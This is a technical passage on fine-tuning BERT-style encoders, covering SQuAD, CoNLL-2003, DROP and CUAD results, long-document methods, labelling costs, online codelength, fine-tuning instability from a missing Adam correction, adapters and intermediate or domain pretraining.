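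When a passage may not contain the answer, the classification token at the front of the sequence stands for "no answer". The no-answer score is $s_{\text{null}}=S\cdot C+E\cdot C$, where $C$ is that token's final vector. The model answers only if the best span scores more than $s_{\text{null}}+\tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that Devlin and colleagues chose to maximise F1 on development data. Suppose a user asks when the mill burned down, but the passage doesn't mention a fire. If the best span scores 6.2 and $s_{\text{null}}$ is 5.8, the model would wrongly give a date with a threshold of 0 but would abstain with a threshold of 1.

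### SQuAD, with and without guaranteed answers

The main test of this method was *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted the answers. They could not copy and paste the paragraph text, which pushed them to phrase questions in their own words.

SQuAD has two measures, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the share of the model's answers that are identical to one a person gave. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the model answers "monsoon trough" and the person highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough", precision is 2 out of 2 and recall is 2 out of 4, which makes an F1 of 67%. The final F1 score is the average over all questions.

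| | SQuAD 1.1, exact match | SQuAD 1.1, F1 | SQuAD 2.0, exact match | SQuAD 2.0, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.3 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Best system without BERT, December 2018 | 86.0 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| BERT-large, single model | 85.1 | 91.8 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| BERT-large, ensemble of seven | 87.4 | 93.2 | not reported | not reported |

On version 1.1, a system without BERT had already passed the human F1. The BERT ensemble, which Devlin and colleagues first trained on TriviaQA, another set of questions, scored 1.5 points higher than that system. The human figure is probably too low, because it scores one person's answer against other people's, and most of the mismatches were over how much of a phrase to include, as with the monsoon trough. A model trained on 87,599 examples can learn how much workers usually highlight, which would explain why BERT's lead over people was 5.1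 points on exact match and only 2.0 on F1.

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can do well by picking the span that looks most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it. Adding distracting sentences to a paragraph did mislead such models. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, made SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. They asked crowdworkers to write questions that mention things from the paragraph and have a plausible wrong answer in it. For example, one paragraph lists the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, an unnamed 1937 treaty protecting whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. The plausible wrong answer is the eagle act, which a model may pick because it is a named law next to the treaty in the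 text.

A strong pre-BERT system that used ELMo's vectors scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where a program that always abstains scores 48.9. When systems wrongly answered unanswerable questions, about half of their answers were the plausible ones the workers had planted. This careful writing made the questions difficult. When Rajpurkar and colleagues generated unanswerable questions automatically, by swapping names, numbers and antonyms, the same system scored 89.6 on development data, compared with 67.6 with the human-written ones.

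On SQuAD 2.0, BERT beat the best earlier score by 5.1 points but was still 6.4 points below the human score. By March 2021, pretrained transformers had passed the human score on this benchmark as well, so BERT's shortfall was not a fixed limit of encoders.

### Tagging names word by word

To find names, the output layer tags every word instead of choosing one start and one end. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes the competition that the standard dataset came from. The dataset has four types of name: persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous group that includes events and adjectives like "Italian". In the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", the right tags are organisation for "U.N.", person for "Ekeus", location for "Baghdad" and "outside" for the other three words. When two names of the same type are adjacent,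 a variant of their tag marks the start of the second name.

BERT may split a rare name such as "Ekeus" into several tokens. Devlin and colleagues classified only the vector of the first token and applied the resulting tag to the whole word. Because each word gets only one tag, the model can't mark a name inside another name, such as "Antwerp" in "University of Antwerp". The dataset's annotators usually marked only the outer name, so this problem rarely arises there.

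BERT added little to the accuracy of finding names. BERT-large scored an F1 of 92.8, counting a name as correct only if its type and both its boundaries were correct. ELMo had scored 92.2, and another 2018 system, from Akbik and colleagues, had scored 93.1. Both earlier systems already used context from the left and the right, and the words that identify a name are usually close to it, so deeper mixing of distant context probably helped little. The best system of 2003 had already scored 88.8, but it relied on lists of known names and the output of two other name-finding programs, neither of which BERT needed.

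The remaining errors may come more from unfamiliar names than from the network. BERT-large scored 96.6 on the development data, which comes from the same days in August 1996 as the training articles, but 92.8 on the test articles from December.

### Answers that are not in the passage

Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, tested models on questions that require counting or arithmetic. They collected 96,567 questions on Wikipedia passages, many of them history articles and reports of American football games. Crowdworkers could submit a question only if an older reading model got it wrong. In one passage, a painting sells for $16.3 million, above a high estimate of $12 million, and the question is how far the price exceeded the estimate. The answer, $4.3 million, appears nowhere in the text, so a model that can only select a span of the passage cannot produce it.

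When Dua and colleagues trained BERT on the DROP benchmark, they had to leave out 45% of the training questions because the answers did not appear as spans in the passage. BERT scored an F1 of 32.7 on the test set, while the researchers scored 96.4. On the development data, BERT's F1 was 70.1 when the answer was a single span and 14.8 when it was a number, and numbers made up 62% of the questions.

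Dua and colleagues then added new output layers to QANet, a reading network without BERT's pretraining. One layer chooses a count from 0 to 9. Another assigns a plus, a minus or a zero to every number in the passage, and ordinary software adds up the result. For the painting, 16.3 million should get a plus, 12 million a minus and all other numbers a zero. This raised F1 on number answers to 44.2, three times BERT's score, although BERT remained better on single spans (70.1 against 64.6). Much of BERT's failure on numbers therefore came from its output layer, which could not produce the answer.

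The new layers still covered only the operations their designers had thought of. The model couldn't count as high as ten, and training considered sums of only two numbers. It also made mistakes on operations it did cover. Given a text in which 25 of 150 men were sick, it answered that 145 were not. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) took a similar approach, with a separate way of predicting each type of answer.

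### Texts longer than 512 tokens

BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once, including both the question and the passage. That is enough for most SQuAD paragraphs but not for a contract or a court judgment. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020), in *Longformer*, list the usual workarounds. Developers either cut the text off, which lost everything after the cut, or first used another program to retrieve promising passages, which lost the answer whenever that program missed the passage containing it.

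Developers could also slide a window along the text. If the window holds 500 tokens of a 5,000-token contract and moves 250 at a time, BERT reads the contract in 19 overlapping windows and the software keeps the highest-scoring span. When BERT reads one window, it can't use a definition that appears only in another. The scores are also hard to compare across windows, because training applies the softmax to one window at a time and the model never learns to rank spans from different windows.

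Longformer changes the attention instead. Each token attends to the 256 tokens on either side of it, and a few chosen tokens, such as those of the question, attend to the whole text and receive attention from all of it. At 4,096 tokens, full attention needs 16.8 million scores per operation, while the local windows need 2.1 million. Beltagy and colleagues started from RoBERTa's weights, used eight copies of its 512 position vectors to cover 4,096 positions, and continued the pretraining on long documents. Longformer is still an encoder, so the 512-token limit does not apply to all encoders. Other researchers kept standard attention within segments and added a second network to combine the segments' vectors, an approach that *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (2022) calls hierarchical.

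The longer input helped most when the evidence was spread out. Longformer scored 2.6 points higher than a RoBERTa that read the text in segments on WikiHop, where a question requires facts from several documents, but only 0.9 points higher on TriviaQA, where the text near the answer is often enough. It also scored 7.4 points higher at detecting extremely partisan news, but that dataset had only 645 articles, about 65 of them for development, so a handful of articles could account for the difference.

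A more recent study, *Beyond Token Limits* (Sebők, Kovács and colleagues, 2025), found even less benefit from reading more of a text. Its models sorted laws, speeches and news reports of at least 512 tokens into 21 policy topics. Longformer did about equally well whether it read the first 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and the larger version of XLM-R, which read only 512, did better. On samples of 500 English texts, the fine-tuned encoders scored F1 values of 0.94 to 0.98, while GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model working from instructions alone, scored 0.70. The encoders' scores may be slightly too high because Sebők and colleagues used some of the test data to decide when to stop training.

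These results are for classification, and the opening of a law is usually enough to identify its topic. They are weak evidence about extraction, because the clause someone needs may be on page 60.

### Contract review with expert labels

Contract review combines most of these difficulties, and companies already pay for it. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) contains 510 commercial contracts, some over 100 pages long, in which law students and lawyers marked 13,101 clauses in 41 categories, such as renewal terms, governing law and promises not to disparage the other party. On average, each category covers only about 0.25% of a contract.

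The students had 70 to 100 hours of training and more than 100 pages of rules, and three more people checked each annotation. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the labels are worth over $2 million and call this figure conservative. They assume that at least four people reviewed each of 9,283 pages, at 5 to 10 minutes per page and $500 an hour. This gives a range of $1.5 million to $3.1 million, so $2 million is above the low end. The hourly rate is also that of a lawyer at a large firm, although students did the first round of labelling. The estimate is based on market rates, and the actual spending may have been much lower. At $2 million, the labels would cost about $150 per clause, compared with 62 cents per question for DROP, whose crowdworkers cost $60,000 in total.

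Hendrycks and colleagues treated each category as a question, in the style of SQuAD 2.0, and slid a window over each contract. More than 99% of the windows contained no relevant clause, and a model trained on them in the normal way learned to predict that no window contained one, so they had to give the empty windows less weight in training. A passage marked by the model counted as correct if the words it shared with the lawyers' clause made up at least half of the words found in either.

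Their main measure is precision at 80% recall. They lowered the model's confidence threshold until it found 80% of the relevant clauses, then calculated what share of the passages it marked were relevant.

| Model | Precision at 80% recall (%) | Precision at 90% recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| BERT-large | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 31.1 | 0.0 |
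| RoBERTa-large | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 44.0 | 17.8 |

With BERT-base, a lawyer would read about eleven irrelevant passages for every relevant one, and with DeBERTa, a little more than one. The zeros probably mean that those models never reached 90% recall at any threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that 80% recall may already save some lawyers a lot of time, but missing a fifth of the clauses is a serious flaw when a review is meant to find the one clause that could sink a deal.

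RoBERTa-base has the same architecture as BERT-base but nearly four times its precision, so BERT's very poor result came largely from its pretraining. Training on ten times as many labelled contracts raised RoBERTa-base's average precision across all recall levels from 27.6% to 42.6%, a gain about as large as the gap between the worst model and the best. Further pretraining on 8 gigabytes of unlabelled contracts added less than three points.

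Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tasks, left out CUAD because all models scored very low on it and some annotations seemed to need revision. For example, annotators marking the parties to a contract sometimes marked just a company's name and sometimes a long phrase around it.

The 2021 precision figures also depend on knowing which threshold yields 80% recall, and in practice finding it requires the correct answers. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, chose thresholds for a public RoBERTa-base model using only 62 of the training contracts, aiming for 90% recall. Tekin corrected these thresholds after seeing the test results, but used the same rule and the same 62 contracts. On the 102 test contracts, the model found 82.2% of the clauses with a precision of 8.2%. It also marked text as an answer for 45.4% of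 the questions that had no answer.

The thresholds account for only part of the drop from 31.1%. Tekin's program kept up to 20 overlapping passages per question, and the precision formula counts each wrong passage but credits a clause only once, however many passages match it. Of the passages the program returned, 20.3% were relevant, so a lawyer would read about four irrelevant ones for each relevant one.

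Language models can now read a whole contract at once and work from a description of each category. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on CUAD's test contracts without fine-tuning. The best, GPT-4.1 mini, had an F1 of 0.64, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.52. These scores can't be compared with the encoders' scores, because an answer counted only if it covered the lawyers' whole clause, and extra text wasn't penalized. They do show that removing the 512-token limit was not enough for mid-2025 models to solve the task.

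CUAD's labels are still used for testing. *MExAS* (2026) turns them into a search problem, in which a system must find every clause of a given category in a collection drawn from all the contracts. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) gives a language model written definitions of the 41 categories. According to one definition, a clause denying liability for liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance for a breach) is the opposite of a liquidated damages clause. A developer who notices a model confusing the two can correct it by adding a sentence to the instructions.

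## The labelled data and training needed for each new task

To correct a fine-tuned encoder, a developer needs newly labelled examples and another round of training, and cannot simply type in a better definition. Each round also produces another full copy of the model. For specialised text, such as medical papers, the encoder may also need further pretraining. Labelling was probably the most expensive part. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU to fine-tune BERT for each of their results, while labels cost from 62 cents for a reading question to about $150 for a contract clause.

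### How many labels BERT needed

In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama and colleagues (2019) argued that a system with a general command of language should reuse what it knows to learn new tasks quickly, so they measured how fast models learned as well as their final scores. They fine-tuned BERT-base on growing portions of SQuAD and MNLI, and did the same with a reading network built on ELMo's vectors. On each task, both models needed about 40,000 examples to come close to their best scores. BERT learned faster, but the researchers still found the number surprisingly high for pretrained models.

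Pretraining was essential to BERT's performance. A transformer with the same design but no pretraining, trained on all the labelled data, scored an F1 of 14.9 on SQuAD, while BERT scored 86.5. The model without pretraining reached 66.3% accuracy on MNLI.

40,000 labels would cost about $25,000 at 62 cents each and $6 million at $150 each. Many developers could accept a lower score to spend less on labels, and how much lower depends on the task. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, fine-tuned BERT-large on full GLUE training sets and on random samples from them. These are their development scores for the four largest tasks.

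| Task | Full training set | Measure | Score, full set | Score, 5,000 examples | Score, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | accuracy | 86.2 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| QQP | 364,000 | F1 | 88.5 | 78.6 | 73.8 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | accuracy | 89.4 | 82.8 | 77.0 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | accuracy | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.1 |

As in Nangia and Bowman's tests, sentiment needed far fewer labels than entailment, probably because a few words such as "dull" or "moving" are often enough to determine the sentiment. The table somewhat understates how much small samples lower scores, because each small-sample score is the best of 20 runs and each full-set score comes from a single run. This probably also explains why 5,000 sentiment examples seem to produce a higher score than 67,000.

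### Measuring the speed of learning in bits

Final scores don't show how quickly a model learned. Yogatama and colleagues imagine one model that reaches 90% accuracy after a hundred examples and then stops improving, and another that needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. The second model scores higher on an ordinary benchmark, even though it learns far more slowly. To account for learning speed, they used online codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit a dataset's labels with the help of a model that learns as the labels are sent.

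Suppose Alice has the sentence pairs and labels of an entailment dataset, and Bob has only the sentence pairs. The first label is one of three, so sending it costs log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Alice and Bob then each train the same model on that one example, with the same random seed, so that their models stay identical. Alice can now use the model's probabilities to encode the second label. A label that the model considers 90% likely costs 0.15 bits, one at 50% costs 1 bit, and one at 10% costs 3.3 bits. They train again on both examples, Alice sends the third label, and so on. The total for a dataset of $N$ examples is

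$$L=\log_2 K+\sum_{n=2}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{q_n}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels and $q_n$ is the probability that the model, after training on the first $n-1$ examples, gives to the right label of example $n$. A fast learner soon gives the right labels high probabilities, which keeps the total low.

Retraining after every example would take far too much computation. Yogatama and colleagues instead divided SQuAD into eight parts of 10,000 examples and MNLI into ten parts of 40,000, and retrained after each part. They calculated the codelength of the first part as if the model had guessed uniformly. BERT's total codelength was 102.4 kilobits on SQuAD and 89.3 on MNLI, compared with 113.0 and 132.2 for ELMo.

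The absolute codelengths look too low for the formula. On MNLI, 40,000 labels at 1.58 bits each take 63.4 kilobits, which leaves about 26 kilobits of BERT's total for the remaining 350,000 labels, or 0.07 bits each. A label takes at least one bit whenever the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, so BERT would have needed an accuracy above 92%. BERT-base scores about 84% on MNLI even after training on the full training set. The codelengths may still be useful for comparing models, with some caution.

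Labelled data from other tasks helped BERT learn SQuAD much faster but barely improved its final score. Before training BERT on SQuAD, Yogatama and colleagues trained it on two other question-answering datasets, entailment, the extraction of facts, and questions about who did what in a sentence. This cut the codelength on SQuAD from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits, but raised F1 at the end of training only from 86.5 to 87.1.

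This version of BERT scored an F1 of 62.9 before training on a single SQuAD question. Normally the output layer's start and end vectors begin as random numbers, so the model's first answers are worthless. Here the vectors had already been trained on other datasets to mark answers, so Alice could use the model's predictions from the first question instead of making 10,000 uniform guesses. Yogatama and colleagues name this as a major reason for the shorter code. The other datasets contain about 2.2 million labelled examples in total, so this reduction depended on a great deal of labelling that other people had already done.

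### Learning a dataset and forgetting it

Labels for one dataset also helped less than a developer might expect on another dataset of the same kind. Yogatama and colleagues tested the BERT they had fine-tuned on SQuAD, with no further training, on four other sets of questions whose answers are spans of a text. They also trained a BERT on all of these datasets and two entailment datasets at once, drawing each batch from a randomly chosen dataset.

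| Test questions | F1 after training on SQuAD only | F1 after training on all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia paragraphs) | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA (written by trivia enthusiasts) | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QuAC (a student's questions in a dialogue) | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL (who did what in a sentence) | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE (facts about a named thing) | 55.3 | 88.2 |

BERT scored 72.5 on TriviaQA when its training included TriviaQA questions, so the drop from 86.5 to 35.6 did not happen because TriviaQA was too hard for it. BERT had learned to answer questions in the style of SQuAD's crowdworkers, about paragraphs like SQuAD's. QuAC is a partial exception. BERT's score on it was low in both columns, so most of the difficulty came from the questions themselves.

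Training one model on a series of tasks can make it worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Yogatama and colleagues trained their SQuAD model further on either TriviaQA or MNLI, and its SQuAD score fell rapidly in both cases. MNLI has its own output layer, so training on it left SQuAD's start and end vectors unchanged, and the drop must have come from changes to the encoder. The researchers tried a wide range of learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, but found none that gave good results on the new task while preserving performance on SQuAD.

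Training on all seven datasets at once avoided the problem. After about 50,000 batches the mixed model did reasonably well on all of them, and on SQuAD it ended only 1.1 points below the model trained on that dataset alone. But the developer has to have all the datasets at the start, or retrain on the full collection for each new task.

### Learning a new type of name from 25 sentences

Some experiments produced far smaller numbers than 40,000. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) removed almost every training sentence that contained a location from the CoNLL-2003 name-finding data, keeping between 5 and 95, and did the same with the miscellaneous class. BERT-base needed about 25 sentences before it began to recognise the rare class at all. Its score then rose quickly and levelled off at around 100 sentences.

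The two studies measured different things. Yogatama and colleagues looked for the point at which more examples stop helping much, while 25 examples is the point at which learning starts. Even the plateau at 100 is not comparable, because Tänzer and colleagues kept the training sentences for the other classes. BERT could learn from those sentences what a name looks like and where it begins and ends, so it had only one new category to learn. Names are also fairly easy to classify from the words next to them, whereas an entailment judgment can depend on any word in either sentence. A developer adding a category to a working system might therefore need only a hundred examples, but one who starts a difficult task from nothing and wants the best possible score needs tens of thousands.

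The threshold also varied between datasets. On biomedical text, where the rare classes were DNA and proteins, BERT needed nearly 50 sentences to start learning and levelled off later. WNUT17 is a dataset of unusual names, and the names in its test set never occur in the training data. BERT scored an F1 of only 44 on it after training on the full set.

Below the threshold, BERT never predicted the rare class, because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit the bulk of the data, and a handful of sentences barely affects the total loss. Tänzer and colleagues replaced the usual output layer in a version called ProtoBERT. It averages the vectors of each class's training examples and assigns a new word to the class with the nearest average, or to no class if none is near enough. They also sampled rare classes more heavily during training. With 15 sentences containing locations, ProtoBERT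 scored about 40 points higher than BERT. On the full datasets, it was slightly better on CoNLL-2003 (89.9 against 89.4) and slightly worse on the biomedical text (73.9 against 75.4). Much of BERT's difficulty with rare classes therefore came from the fine-tuning method, and the encoder's vectors already contained useful information about those classes.

Wrong labels hurt BERT's performance much less than scarce ones did. Scrambling 30% of the labels in CoNLL-2003 lowered the score on clean validation data by only 0.9 points, provided that training stopped in time. BERT learned the common patterns first, then stopped improving for several passes over the data, and only later memorised the errors. After four passes, the wrongly labelled examples still had unusually high losses, and a simple cut-off on the loss identified them with an F1 of 94 or more. This suggests that a developer with a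 fixed budget should often buy more labels and check each one less. However, the scrambled labels were random. If annotators consistently misunderstand a category, BERT will learn their mistakes as a pattern.

### Why identical runs could fail

A developer with enough labels could still end up with a useless model. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks and changed only the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. One seed set the starting values of the output layer's 2,048 weights, and the other set the order of the training examples. The researchers ran all 625 combinations of 25 sets of starting values and 25 orders on each of three small datasets, and 225 on SST-2.

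The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 6.9 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and 0.3 points on SST-2, which has 67,000. Many runs on small datasets were no more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The starting weights of the output layer contributed about as much to the spread as the order of the data, although that layer contains only 0.0006% of the model's weights.

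The best RTE run scored 77.3%, seven points above the figure Liu and colleagues had published for the same BERT. On CoLA the best run scored 67.6, almost level with RoBERTa's 68.0. Some published differences between models may therefore reflect how many runs each team did. But part of the improvement is luck, because Dodge and colleagues picked the winner using RTE's 277 validation pairs. An accuracy of 70% on that many pairs has a standard error of nearly three points, so the best of 625 runs is likely to be one that happened to suit those pairs. Phang and colleagues unintentionally showed the same noise when they twice chose the best of 20 BERT runs on the full RTE training set and got 70.0% once and 74.0% the other time.

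Dodge and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing among restarts. Bad runs were usually recognizable early, so it was better to start many and abandon most. With enough computing for 20 full runs on the paraphrase task MRPC, the best plan was to start 41, train each for 30% of the full length, and finish only the 11 most promising.

#### Small data or poor optimisation

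Devlin and colleagues noticed that BERT-large was unstable when fine-tuned on small datasets. Later researchers mostly blamed the lack of data or the model forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (2020) and rejected them.

To test the effect of training set size, researchers cut three training sets to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned BERT-large on each with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes over the data, many more runs failed than on the full sets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full sets, no runs failed on two of the tasks and only one failed on the third. Accuracy was still lower than with the full sets, so having less data did hurt, but the runs had failed because they were trained for too few steps.

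Mosbach and colleagues also rejected forgetting as the cause of the failed runs, concluding that poor optimisation came first and caused the forgetting. A model that forgets an old task while learning a new one should at least learn the new one, but these runs never fitted even their own training examples. They found that almost no gradient reached the lower layers, so only the top of the network changed much. BERT did lose some of its ability to predict masked words, but mainly in the top ten or so of its 24 layers, and the same layers also changed in successful runs, though less.

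Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, traced much of the trouble to a missing step in the training code, which Mosbach and colleagues also examined. BERT's training used a version of Adam, a standard algorithm that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It changes the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the original algorithm corrects them. The code released with BERT left the correction out, and several popular software libraries copied the omission. As a result, the update at step $t$ was too large by a factor of

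$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

With the usual values of $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the updates are 3.2 times their intended size at the first step, about 6.5 times at the tenth, 3.2 times at the hundredth and 1.3 times at the thousandth. Three passes over RTE in batches of 32 take about 235 steps, so the updates are still 2.2 times their intended size at the end. Three passes over MNLI take about 37,000 steps, so nearly all of the updates are close to their intended size. The code also raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, which made the early updates smaller but did not remove the error.

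Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 50 times on each of four small datasets, with and without the correction. The correction sharply reduced the spread of scores on all four. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. Many researchers had blamed small datasets because everyone trained for a fixed number of passes. A small dataset therefore meant a short run, and the updates were too large for almost all of it.

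Mosbach and colleagues recommended the corrected algorithm, a small learning rate and 20 passes instead of three. The table gives the mean over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Recipe | RTE (accuracy) | MRPC (F1) | CoLA (Matthews correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe, 3 passes | 50.9 (4.5) | 84.0 (3.9) | 45.6 (25.6) |
| Corrected Adam, 20 passes | 67.3 (2.7) | 90.3 (0.8) | 62.1 (1.8) |

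A run of 20 passes takes nearly seven times as long as a run of three. It still takes less computation than the older habit of doing 20 three-pass runs and keeping the best, which adds up to 60 passes. BERT-base did not have the problem, so a developer could also avoid it by using that smaller model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the pretrained weights in up to six of BERT-large's top layers with random values before fine-tuning, on the theory that these layers had become too specialised in predicting masked words. With corrected Adam and three passes over the training data, this raised mean accuracy on RTE from 69.5% to 72.6%, and on MNLI with 1,000 examples from 52.2% to 66.4%. Longer training alone raised the MNLI figure to 67.5%, and combining the two raised it to 68.8%, so their benefits largely overlapped.

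Several earlier remedies did much less once Adam worked properly. Mixout, which randomly reset weights to their pretrained values during training, no longer helped consistently. Pulling all the weights gently towards their pretrained values brought no noticeable improvement. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, later repeated the comparison with more measures of stability, and resetting the top layers was the only method that consistently helped. They also found instability that was not visible in average scores. With the corrected algorithm, nearly all runs worked, but retraining BERT on RTE with a different seed still changed its answers to 13.8% of the test pairs on average. Resetting the top layers reduced this only to 10.0%.

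### One copy of the model per task

Ordinary fine-tuning produces a new set of weights for each task. BERT-large has 340 million weights, which take up 1.36 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. That is easy to store for one task, but a cloud service with a thousand customers, each with their own classifier, would have to store 1.36 terabytes and keep loading different models into memory.

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) proposed adapters as a remedy. An adapter is a very small network inserted into the layers of the pretrained model. Fine-tuning trains only the adapters, the output layer and a few scaling weights, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. All tasks can then share one copy of BERT, with a small file of extra weights for each task. Learning a new task can't damage an old one, because no task changes the shared weights.

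In BERT-large, an adapter takes a token's vector of 1,024 numbers and reduces it to a shorter vector of, say, 64 numbers. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to 1,024 numbers and adds it to the original vector. The adapter's weights start close to zero, so at first it adds almost nothing and the network behaves like the pretrained BERT. If the initial weights are too large, training may fail. For vectors of length $d$ and a short vector of length $m$, each adapter has $2md+d+m$ weights, or 132,160 here. Two adapters in each of the 24 layers add 6.3 million weights, or about 25 megabytes.

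Adapters scored an average of 80.0 on GLUE when Houlsby and colleagues chose the adapter size separately for each task, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning needed nine copies of BERT, counting MNLI's two test sets as separate tasks, while the shared model and all the adapters together took up 1.3 times the space of a single copy. The loss was larger on MNLI, where accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.9%, but on RTE the adapters did slightly better than full fine-tuning. On SQuAD, an extraction task, adapters with a short vector of 64 numbers scored an F1 of 90.4, against 90.7 for full fine-tuning. Adapters with a short vector of only two numbers scored 89.9.

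Fine-tuning only BERT's top layer worked much less well than using adapters. On MNLI with BERT-base, it trained about 9 million weights and reached 77.8% accuracy, while adapters with 2 million weights reached 83.7%. The adapters probably did better because they can change the processing in every layer.

Houlsby and colleagues tested BERT-base on 17 more classification tasks, with training sets of 900 to 330,000 examples. It averaged 73.7% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 73.3% with adapters. For comparison, they ran an automatic search for the best network without BERT, which averaged 72.7%. For each task, the search took a week on 30 machines and tried more than 10,000 networks on average. BERT's accuracy advantage on these tasks was only about a point, and the larger benefit was that nobody had to design or search for a network.

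Adapters reduced the storage needed for each new task but not the number of labels. They didn't necessarily shorten training either, since the researchers tried up to 20 passes over the data on GLUE and repeated each run five times. *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024) reports that later designs with one adapter per layer instead of two performed about as well. It also describes the use of adapters to fine-tune large language models.

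### Borrowing labels from another task

Developers could reduce the number of new labels they needed by first fine-tuning on a related task that already had plenty. Phang and colleagues studied this systematically by fine-tuning the pretrained BERT-large on a large intermediate task, replacing the output layer, and fine-tuning it again on the target task. When the intermediate task was MNLI, with its 393,000 labelled examples, development accuracy on RTE rose from 70.0% to 83.4%. It was still 82.7% with only 1,000 RTE training examples instead of 2,500.

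RTE and MNLI are nearly the same task, however, and with less similar pairs, scores rose little or fell. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, training on MNLI first lowered the score from 62.1 to 59.8, and from 54.0 to 44.0 with 1,000 examples. An artificial intermediate task, detecting sentences with swapped words, made BERT worse on every other task in the main comparison except WNLI, where the researchers gave the same fixed answer throughout. Choosing the best intermediate task for each target task, or none if that worked better, raised the GLUE average from 80.4 to 81.8.

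Intermediate training also made failed runs rarer. With 5,000 sentiment examples, failures fell from five in 20 runs to one. Some of this benefit probably came from compensating for the faulty version of Adam, but when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the correct algorithm, training on MNLI first still raised RTE accuracy from 69.5% to 81.8%.

It was hard to predict which intermediate tasks would help. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) tested 110 pairs of tasks on RoBERTa and found that intermediate tasks requiring complex reasoning tended to work best, but could not identify which skills carried over. Intermediate training sometimes hurt results, possibly in part because RoBERTa forgot some of its pretraining. *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*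 (2024) compared automatic methods for choosing the intermediate task and found only marginal gains overall. In practice, developers had to try several tasks and compare the results on development data, which required more training runs. Intermediate training also works with adapters, as *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) reports, so it doesn't require a full copy of the model for each task.

### Further pretraining on specialised text

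Engineers could also use unlabelled text from the target field as a substitute for labels. BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, which contain relatively little language from medical research or commercial contracts. To adapt it, they could continue masked language modelling on text from the field before fine-tuning on labelled examples. ULMFiT had already included a similar step in 2018.

The best-known example is *BioBERT* (2019). Its developers started from BERT's weights and continued pretraining on abstracts and full articles from two biomedical databases. This took 23 days on eight V100 graphics chips, or about 4,400 chip-hours, compared with an hour or less for a typical fine-tuning run. But the pretraining only had to be done once. After the team released the weights, anyone could fine-tune BioBERT to find names, extract relations or answer questions. As a rough guide to the gain,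 Tänzer and colleagues list an F1 of 77.6 for BioBERT on their biomedical name-finding dataset and 75.4 for their own BERT-base. Different teams trained the two models, so the extra pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more broadly, on eight classification tasks from biomedicine, computer science, news and reviews. Further pretraining on text from the task's field improved results whether labelled examples were plentiful or scarce. Pretraining next on the task's own texts, without their labels, improved results again. Developers who lacked the resources to pretrain on a whole field could get similar benefits by selecting additional text that resembled the task's.

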